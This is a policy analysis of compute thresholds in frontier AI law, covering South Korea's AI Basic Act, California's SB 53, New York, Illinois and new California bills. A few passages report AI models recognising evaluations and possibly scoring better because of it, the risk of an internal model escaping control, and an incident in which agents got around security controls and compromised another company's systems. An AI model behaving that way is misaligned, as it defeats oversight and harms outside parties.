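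These forecasts extrapolate from rising investment in training. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.6-fold a year. If other leading developers follow Anthropic and make progress without larger runs, fewer models will cross 10²⁶ than Epoch AI projected. That would reduce the regulator's workload but make the threshold less reliable, because some of the world's most capable models could stay below it.

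Regulators elsewhere therefore face the same dilemma as the Commission does with the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A higher threshold would exempt models far behind the frontier, but it would also exempt more of the capable models that were trained efficiently.

### Hooker's objection and the reply

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, asks in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) whether there is any point at which more compute changes a model's risk. A legislature that sets a threshold assumes that such a point exists, or at least that it has picked a sensible place to draw the line. Hooker finds the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and concludes that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024),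 a policy paper from the AI company where Hooker then worked, similarly argued that more training compute doesn't necessarily mean more risk.

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. The news site Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls compute an imperfect proxy and says it would be foolish to use compute alone to decide whether a company may release a model. It proposes using compute to select the models that need evaluation, then using the evaluations to determine what happens to them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) likewise opposes treating the threshold as an end in itself and calls for a mechanism for updating it.

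This reply works well against the complaint that many large models are harmless, because testing a harmless model above the threshold costs its developer some money but does no great damage. It works much less well against the complaint that small models can be dangerous, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. Anthropic's disclosure and the figures on algorithmic efficiency both support this second complaint, and they have made Hooker's case stronger than it was in 2024.

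Defenders of a filter should therefore probably accept a low threshold and use evaluations to sort out the extra models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 that a line at 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while rich laboratories could easily absorb the expense. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his view that the proposed line was about a hundred times below the 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models. Four days later Anthropic published a much lower figure for most of its own models, so the gap is smaller than he thought, at least for those. His point about fixed costs still holds, but its force depends on what the law requires just above the line. A low threshold is much easier to defend if developers there only have to notify the government and run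 a standard set of tests than if they also need full safety frameworks and outside audits.

Updating the threshold would help too, and the Institute for Law & AI calls updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. The institute warns that without it, a law may soon stop covering the systems its drafters had in mind. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a regulator would have to cut the threshold by more than half every six months to keep covering that capability.

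### The alternatives

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the key steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers measure how much more often the first group succeeds. The result is a far better indicator of danger than a FLOP count. But the test requires a finished model and a lot of expert time, and Epoch AI's database alone has over 3,700 models, so there has to be some way to choose which ones to test. The results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's own audits, 机器之心 reports, Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being evaluated, which may partly explain its good score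 for behaviour.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It comes from the model itself, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed it as a good candidate for one such metric. Pachocki meant it for limits that companies would set voluntarily, but a legislature could in principle use it too.

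Kaplan objects that loss also fails to capture the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 has almost the same pretraining loss as its older GPT-4o, but o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o scores 127. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scores 137, before it stopped o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan adds that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't choose models by their loss. Kaplan also argues that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

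The measure is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain's 2026 analysis for the independent evaluator METR. OpenAI's scores on a general capability index didn't accelerate as much. A legislator who set a limit in 2025 based on the earlier trend would have badly misjudged when models would reach it.

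A threshold based on a company's spending does not depend on any single training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. A company like that would be above any plausible spending threshold, however efficiently it trained each model. Spending also includes experiments, synthetic data and failed runs, which contribute much of a laboratory's capability. But a spending threshold identifies companies without showing which of their models are dangerous. It could also cover a cloud business that spends billions on serving customers and never trains a frontier model, and miss a small firm that cheaply produces a powerful model by distilling someone else's.

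A revenue threshold uses a figure that accountants already calculate, and it spares small firms more directly than a compute threshold does. Some American laws and proposals use revenue or spending alongside compute. But a revenue threshold alone would exempt a well-funded laboratory that hasn't started selling anything.

User numbers have a similar gap, because they are zero until release. In November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its index, against 179.4 for the best model it had released, and no outside customer was using it. Regulators therefore can't use user numbers or sales to detect the risk that a model could escape control inside the company that built it. User numbers are a better guide to how far the damage would spread if a popular model failed, and the EU includes them among its criteria for that sort of reason.

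Case-by-case designation, which the EU allows alongside its presumption, is the most flexible option. It can cover a small model that turns out to be dangerous, but developers can't predict whether a model will be designated, and companies can challenge the decision in court. Officials also have to learn that a model exists and suspect that it is dangerous before they can designate it, and most developers don't publish the facts that would raise suspicion. A compute threshold with a duty to notify brings at least some models to their attention automatically. Designation is therefore more useful as an addition to a threshold than as a replacement, provided the authority has enough staff to look for models below the threshold.

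## South Korea's threshold and the tests added to it

Of the twelve countries compared at the start, only South Korea has a compute threshold in a national law that is in force. A threshold alone would also cover large models that pose little danger, so the South Korean government added two more tests. A developer has extra safety duties only if its AI took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, uses the most advanced technology, and could cause broad and serious harm. Because the added tests only narrow the class, a very capable model trained with less compute stays outside it, however much harm it could do.

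### Where the number comes from

Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of rules in the Act: transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and wider governance duties for high-impact AI. The frontier rules, in Article 32, apply above a certain amount of cumulative training compute. The National Assembly wrote this test into the Act but left the amount to the government, which set it in the enforcement decree.

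The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. Article 24 of the decree contains the compute figure and the two other tests, as the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains. The government can therefore change or drop those tests as easily as it can change the compute figure.

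The September 2025 draft had the same compute threshold but left the further criteria for the minister to announce, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Moving the criteria into the decree gave developers more certainty, since the minister can't rewrite a decree alone, but the criteria are still worded very generally.

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which drafted the decree, said it chose 10²⁶ FLOP because of regulation abroad, citing the same figure in American regulation, and because of progress in AI technology. The shared number is convenient for developers that sell in both California and South Korea, because they can compare one running total of compute with both thresholds. But several dozen models that the EU presumes to have systemic risk fall below 10²⁶ FLOP.

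The threshold in the decree is the total number of operations used over training. Some English accounts, including Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, wrongly describe it as a number of operations per second. Reaching that speed would take 100 billion of the chips in the earlier example, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second.

The government has since revised the decree but did not change the threshold. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* reported the approval of the new version, which accompanied amendments to the Act that took effect on 21 July 2026. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the ministry's proposal for this revision, which covered matters such as public procurement and which groups count as vulnerable in their access to AI, including jobseekers and farmers. In August, BSA (2026) still gave the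 threshold as 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Three tests, all of which must be met

English-language guides use several names for AI that meets all three tests. The most common is "high-performance AI", and others include "large-scale AI" and "large-scale advanced AI".

**Training compute.** The computation used across the stages of training must total at least 10²⁶ FLOP. A draft of the ministry's safety notice, quoted by BSA, would count all "training-related computation", including fine-tuning and data preparation, but would let developers exclude computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. A developer that restarts after a failed run could presumably exclude the failed run. It is less clear whether a developer must count the computation used to generate synthetic text with a larger model, which was 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier example, because this could be either data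 preparation or ordinary use of the larger model.

The test of whether a model uses the most advanced technology depends on what other developers are doing. A model that used the best methods in 2026 may look ordinary by 2028, and it would then drop out of the class even though its training compute hasn't changed. This helps with a problem in the EU, where a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models far behind the frontier. However, the decree gives no benchmark score or ranking that a developer could use to determine when its technology stops being the most advanced.

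The AI must pose a risk of **widespread and significant effects** on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights. Some summaries, including Shin & Kim's, mention only fundamental rights. BSA notes that the South Korean constitution protects a wide range of rights, including equality, privacy, free expression and property. Almost any popular chatbot could affect one of these, so how narrow the test is depends mostly on the words "widespread" and "significant".

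Under Article 33 of the Act, a company that is unsure whether its product is high-impact AI can ask the ministry. KLRI's list of the Act's articles has no equivalent for high-performance AI, so developers seem to apply the tests themselves, at least initially.

In the EU, exceeding the compute threshold creates a presumption that the provider has to rebut, whereas in South Korea it is only one of three conditions. A developer that thinks its model fails any of these conditions can continue as before, and if the ministry disagrees, it would presumably have to show that the model meets all three. The table compares the results for four hypothetical models, assuming that each could cause broad and serious harm.

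| Model | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, among the most advanced | In the tier | In the class |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, outdated technology | Presumed in; the provider can argue for an exception | Outside |
| 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, among the most advanced | In the tier | Outside |
| 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, among the most advanced | In if it matches the leading models; the Commission can designate it | Outside |

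The South Korean rule handles the second model better than the EU's does, because it avoids a pointless procedure. It handles the last two worse, because its tests can only remove models, while the EU uses capability both to add models below its threshold and to remove models above it.

### Which models are in the class

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any model meets all three tests. The two models that Epoch AI puts above 10²⁶ FLOP both came out in the first half of 2025 and are well behind the newest models, so they could easily fail the technology test. The newest models would pass that test, but their developers rarely publish compute totals.

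The class probably contains a few foreign models at most. According to Anthropic's December disclosure, most of the company's 2026 models fall outside Article 32, though its largest models may be above the threshold, as may some of its rivals'. The ministry depends on developers to tell it which of their models are in the class.

### What Article 32 requires

For AI that meets all three tests, the developer must:

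1. identify its risks over the whole life cycle, including development and training;
2. assess those risks;
3. mitigate them;
4. set up a risk management system to monitor safety incidents and respond to them;
5. submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

These duties resemble the EU's for models with systemic risk, but they are less specific. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act expressly requires adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity. South Korea's Article 32 does not, though a developer would probably need both to do its risk assessment properly. Like the EU, South Korea sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop, and it doesn't require permission to release a model.

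Article 32 leaves the methods to a ministerial notice, which was still a draft when BSA commented on it in August 2026. According to the International Trade Administration, the ministry had already published guidelines on the safety of advanced AI, but these are not binding. The draft is therefore the best guide to what the ministry wants to make compulsory, though the ministry could still change it.

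The draft's most concrete part is incident reporting. It defines a safety incident as a case in which a malfunction "or a similar cause" turns a risk into actual harm, or seriously harms public safety. The definition does not mention loss of control. A developer would have to make a first report within 24 hours of learning of an incident. A report on its initial response would be due within seven days of the first report, and a final report within 15 days of the first. The final report would have to cover the cause, the scale of the harm, the removal of any remaining risk and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

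The 24-hour deadline is closer to those in the EU and California than BSA implies. BSA objects that it is much shorter, but its EU figures are for high-risk uses. The Code of Practice is the better comparison for frontier models, and its shortest deadline is two days. California also allows only 24 hours in the most urgent cases.

BSA's stronger point is that the draft doesn't make clear when the 24 hours begin. A company may suspect an incident on Monday, think it likely on Wednesday and confirm it on Friday. BSA wants the deadline to run from confirmation, which would prevent false alarms but give companies a reason to investigate slowly. BSA also warns that if companies must report every risk that comes true, they may list fewer risks in their assessments so that fewer events qualify. As BSA suggests, the ministry could largely avoid this by naming the harms that must be reported, such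 as death, serious injury or major property damage.

Under the draft, a company that makes a "substantial modification" to someone else's AI takes on all the Article 32 duties if the change brings the model into the class. For example, a firm might fine-tune a base model that took 9.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, using 1% as much computation and bringing the total to about 1.005 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That firm would have to assess risks from the original training without having seen the training data or the developer's test results. The original developer would have no Article 32 duties, because its model is below the threshold.

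BSA is right that this puts the duty on the party that knows least. But ordinary fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, so it would push a model over the threshold only if the base model were just below it. Firms that do much heavier further training would cross the threshold more often, but they are better able to assess what they have built. BSA's proposal to limit a modifier's duties to the risks from its own changes would deal with the unfair cases, but it would leave nobody responsible under Article 32 for the risks in the base model.

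### The separate duties for high-impact uses

The duties for high-impact AI apply regardless of training compute. High-impact uses include hiring, loan assessment, healthcare, energy and transport. A provider must plan how to manage risks, explain the AI's results and protect users, and must assign people to supervise the AI. According to Shin & Kim, it must also keep records of these measures for five years and post the main points on its website or at its premises. Providers submit Article 32 results to the minister instead.

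Both sets of duties can apply to the same AI. If a hospital software company built a diagnostic tool on a model in the high-performance class, the model's developer would owe the Article 32 duties, and the software company would owe the high-impact duties for the tool. If the developer sold such a tool itself, it would owe both.

### Foreign companies, inspections and fines

The Act covers AI from abroad that affects South Korean users or the South Korean market, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 32 would achieve little if it applied only to companies based in South Korea, because the most advanced developers are mostly American and Chinese. The Act makes an exception for national security.

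A foreign company without an address or office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of more than a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

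A company that has paid a fine for ignoring a corrective order must also appoint a representative. The representative's tasks include submitting the Article 32 results on the company's behalf. The leading laboratories earn far more than the revenue thresholds, so they would need a representative if they had no South Korean office. A new laboratory with a powerful model but little revenue and few users would not need one, and the ministry would have to enforce the law against it abroad.

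The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation or suspend a service that threatens safety. Fines go up to 30 million won, or about $21,000. Cooley lists the grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order and refusing an inspection. A breach of Article 32 is not among them, so a developer that never assesses its model's risks would face a fine only if the ministry investigated and issued an order, and the developer ignored it.

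The maximum fine is $21,000. For a company whose total revenue is just high enough to require a representative, that is 0.003% of annual revenue, compared with up to 3% in the EU. No large developer would change its plans to avoid such a fine, so the South Korean rules depend on the power to suspend a service and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

Even these powers are mostly on hold, because the ministry's grace period covers corrective orders as well as investigations and fines, according to Shin & Kim. The duties already apply, but a developer that ignores Article 32 is unlikely to face enforcement before late January 2027 unless it causes deaths, human rights violations or similarly serious harm.

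### Was South Korea first?

The EU and California both had safety duties for frontier AI in effect before South Korea, which claims to have been the first in the world. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk have applied since 2 August 2025, more than five months before South Korea's Article 32 took effect. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, also slightly before Article 32. South Korea promulgated its Act in January 2025, before California passed its law, but the EU's Act was already in force by then.

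It is more defensible to say that South Korea was the first of the twelve countries compared here to put such duties into a national statute, since the EU is a union of states and California is only one state. 김 and 오마르 (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a Korean-language report from the Washington think tank ITIF, also call the Act the first law in the world to combine AI strategy, industrial promotion and regulation, but that claim is about the Act's structure and has little to do with frontier safety.

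### Criticism and the ministry's answers

The English version of ITIF's 2025 report, *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, praises the Act's industrial policy but calls labelling rules and compute thresholds "blunt obligations". It also criticizes the Act for relying on reports about process instead of measuring performance. The Korean version adds that such duties create paperwork and waste resources without making companies more accountable.

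ITIF published this in September 2025, while the decree was still a draft. The final decree partly addresses the criticism of bluntness, because a large training run alone no longer puts a model in the class. The complaint about process is harder to answer, because a developer can meet Article 32 by identifying risks, taking some measures and submitting a report, and no standard determines whether the resulting model is safe enough. But performance standards need reliable tests of dangerous capabilities, and the tests available so far are expensive and imperfect. The reports at least give the ministry information it can use to design better rules.

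The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, focused on other parts of the draft. It asked the ministry for more precise definitions and raised "serious concerns" about the transparency duties, impact assessments and the process for deciding which AI is high-impact (CCIA, 2025).

In September 2025 the ministry presented the draft decree as "minimum necessary regulation", with a guidance period before any fines (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*). After the consultation it kept the decree largely as drafted and promised to manage it flexibly (MLex, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). This approach gave companies time but left in place most of the wording they disliked, and a later minister could apply the same text much more strictly.

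Other critics thought the draft was too weak. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reported complaints about the delayed penalties and about a definition of high-impact AI that leaves out some surveillance systems. The government could have used the decree to add sectors to the ten in the Act, but the draft added none.

In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group of academics, companies and civil society organisations to review the Act. BSA, which took part, expected the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion, whether the Article 32 duties should attach to models or systems, and who should bear them. BSA therefore asked the ministry to postpone the safety notice, so that companies wouldn't prepare for rules that might soon change. The request is reasonable, but granting it would leave Article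 32 without binding methods for longer, when the ministry is already hardly enforcing it.

Most companies have more ordinary problems with the Act. By late September, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency (조 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). The newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported the same month that firms were still unsure which uses count as high-impact, and that the ministry was revising its guidelines on that question. In November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it remained unclear who owes which duties. She also saw gaps in liability and compensation when an AI acting on its own causes an accident (김 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

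Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, told a government seminar on 1 October 2026 that neither the high-impact category nor the compute-based one can adequately manage the risks of frontier AI, because these models are becoming more general and less predictable so quickly. 서 (2026) reported his remarks for iNews24 in *하정우 부위원장 “안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수”*. His view fits the evidence on efficient training. A frontier model can stay below 10²⁶ FLOP and have no particular high-impact use, in which case neither category covers it.

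Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, told the same seminar that South Korea had to develop its own safe frontier AI. Doing so might help the country evaluate foreign models independently, as another speaker recommended, but it wouldn't bring any more models under Article 32.

### The amendment bills and the November decision

One of the nine amendment bills from the summer of 2026 would fill much of this gap by letting the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and other lawmakers introduced it on 3 August. According to 안, the sponsors argued that current law has only general rules on high-impact AI and lacks a proper system for managing high-risk models and responding to cyber threats.

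That account understates Article 32, which already requires risk management for some very large models. But the sponsors are right that the ministry has no way to add a dangerous model that does not meet the three tests. Designation would work somewhat like the European Commission's power to add models below its own threshold, and would also depend on officials learning about the model first.

A bill introduced on 25 June by Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party would require companies to define in advance what an AI agent is allowed to do, and to manage the security and malfunction risks of connecting it to outside systems. This duty would depend on how the AI operates, so even a small model could fall under it if it had access to a company's payment system. The other bills that 안 describes mostly deal with labelling, training data, public bodies and the protection of workers and children.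 In early August, seven of the nine bills were before the responsible committee and two were still open for public notice.

On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a common approach for all ministries, which says they should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The committee calls this the Korea AI Legislative Framework (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*). Ha said the aim was to make the law predictable for companies and reassuring for the public (조).

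The decision makes a separate frontier AI statute less likely and amendments to Article 32 the obvious route for any change. Kim Sung-won's bill fits that approach in form because it amends the Act. Its subject fits less well, because the committee wants separate legislation for defence and security, which the Act excludes. The bill's supporters could reply that a commercial model belongs under the Act even if it endangers national security.

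The working group's draft proposals would fix inconsistent terms, keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum and leave AI agents to existing law, 박 reported on 9 December. Leaving agents to existing law is hard to reconcile with Kim Hyun's bill, and the preference for minimal regulation makes a broad power of designation less likely. However, the proposals don't bind the ministry or the National Assembly, and the grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, before either has settled what Article 32 should cover.

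## The United States: state thresholds and federal proposals

Congress has never passed a law that singles out AI models by their training compute. President Biden introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which South Korea later adopted, in his 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators had already copied the figure into their own bills, and it is now law in California, New York and Illinois.

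### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Any company training a model above the threshold, or planning to, had to report its training plans, its measures to protect the model's weights (parameters) and the results of its safety tests. The company didn't need permission to train or release a model.

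The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. These biological models are usually much smaller than chatbots, and one might help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. The developer with 20,000 chips from the earlier example would reach the lower threshold in about 83 minutes.

*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) argues that the 10²⁶ threshold has no strong technical basis and points out that no model on the market had crossed it when Biden set it in his executive order. The first model to cross it, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The order treated its compute thresholds as placeholders until the Commerce Department developed better criteria, so the states that copied 10²⁶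 have kept it in use much longer than its drafters seem to have planned.

### Which models and companies California covers

California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, would have imposed duties on developers and on companies that rent out computing power. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, this requirement was among the bill's most controversial parts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. The law blog Regulatory Oversight, in *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), called SB 53 the first American legislation to use a minimum compute threshold.

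SB 53 applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching number formats. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. The list doesn't explicitly include computation used to generate training text with another model, so the distillation problem largely remains. SB 53 also sets no lower threshold for biological models, and a model that only handles DNA probably isn't general enough to count as a frontier model.

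California also treats firms that modify other people's models differently from South Korea's draft notice. In South Korea, a firm that fine-tunes a base model of 9.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP and brings the total above 10²⁶ would take on all the safety duties. In California it would probably have none, because the state defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model, and this firm has used about 1% of it. This is fairer to the firm, but it would leave nobody with duties for the modified model, since the original developer stayed below the threshold.

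The second test is whether the company is a "large frontier developer", meaning that it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with no sales and no high-revenue affiliates is therefore not "large", however much compute it uses. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich parent company from avoiding the rules by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

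Some of these limits were concessions to opponents. The bill's supporters raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### What SB 53 requires

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who disclose serious dangers.

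A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and justify the change.

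When a large developer releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. By default, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The internal-use duty matters because it covers models that have no customers, such as the unreleased Anthropic model that scored higher than any model the company was selling.

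These provisions all concern "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines narrowly as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the statute lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The EU defines systemic risk more broadly, and CSIS concluded that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current state law.

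The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.002% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty. An employee it punished for speaking up could still sue it.

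A large developer can also be liable for breaking its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which is probably the law's most useful feature. The duty to publish and justify changes makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the first version's contents, so a company can limit this liability by promising little from the start.

California's law is also slow to update. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, and the legislature then decides, whereas the European Commission can amend its threshold itself. California may need a change sooner, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10²⁶ FLOP and a frontier framework only has to cover frontier models. Anthropic can qualify as a large frontier developer through one very large model and have no framework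 duties for its models below the threshold.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025, and an amendment in March 2026 brought its terms close to California's. The original text covered distilled models, according to the Center for Data Innovation, and the amendment removed that coverage. For the sake of uniformity, New York thus gave up a partial remedy for one of the best-known weaknesses of compute thresholds.

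New York still differs in three ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White of the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, down from $30 million before the amendment (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The new office may be the most important difference because it can respond to new developments without waiting for the legislature.

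Illinois went further than both when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Large developers there must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year, which no other state requires, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

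The law firm also argues that the three laws together set a national standard in practice, because no leading developer will stay out of all three states. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the states coordinated the laws. Either way, a developer can meet most of its duties in all three states with one framework, which weakens the complaint that state rules are a patchwork, at least for frontier models.

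### Is disclosure enough?

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, compared the three laws in October 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This argument is persuasive because a legislature that had prescribed particular safety tests in 2024 would probably have chosen tests that the 2026 models pass easily or can identify as tests.

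In November the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice. Under the approach it describes, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The report argues that acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. It presents this approach as a way to address both risks, with California acting first to produce evidence that later laws can use.

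SB 53 does much better at trusting developers than at verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but the statute gives it no power to test a model or inspect a company. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got around security controls and compromised another company's systems in an incident involving Hugging Face. According to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of a bill to strengthen SB 53, it remains unclear whether that incident or any other in the past year met the law's reporting threshold. Most of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose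 them.

### AB 1 and SB 27

On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed emergency shutdown powers, minimum safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Two bills followed on 7 December. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, and Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would slow down AI research.

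| | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (bill) | SB 27 (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Company test for the strictest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development | Over $1 billion spent on it in the past 12 months |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework | Assess risks before internal use; accept state-assigned evaluators | Limit the share of compute used for research; wait before using new models for it |
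| Strongest sanction or power | $1 million per violation | Order to suspend training, use or release | Court orders and daily fines |

According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1 would cut the model threshold to a tenth of its current level and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The lower threshold would cover many of the efficiently trained models that SB 53 misses. Developers would have to report incidents to the government within 24 hours, or alert an authority within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. State-assigned evaluators would work inside large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. These powers would provide much of the verification that SB 53 lacks.

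Both bills measure a company by its research spending instead of its revenue, which closes the gap for well-funded laboratories without sales. The previous year, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had proposed regulating the large companies that build frontier AI, as the United States does with banks and insurers, because rules based on a model's features quickly become outdated. The bills move California only part of the way towards that approach, since both keep a compute threshold alongside the spending test.

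### How a cap differs from a reporting trigger

A reporting trigger applies to the total computation used to develop one model. A developer that crosses it has to file documents or assess risks, but can keep training as much as it likes. SB 27's cap would apply to a company's whole supply of computing power. It would be illegal for a very large developer to use more than a certain percentage of that supply for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research.

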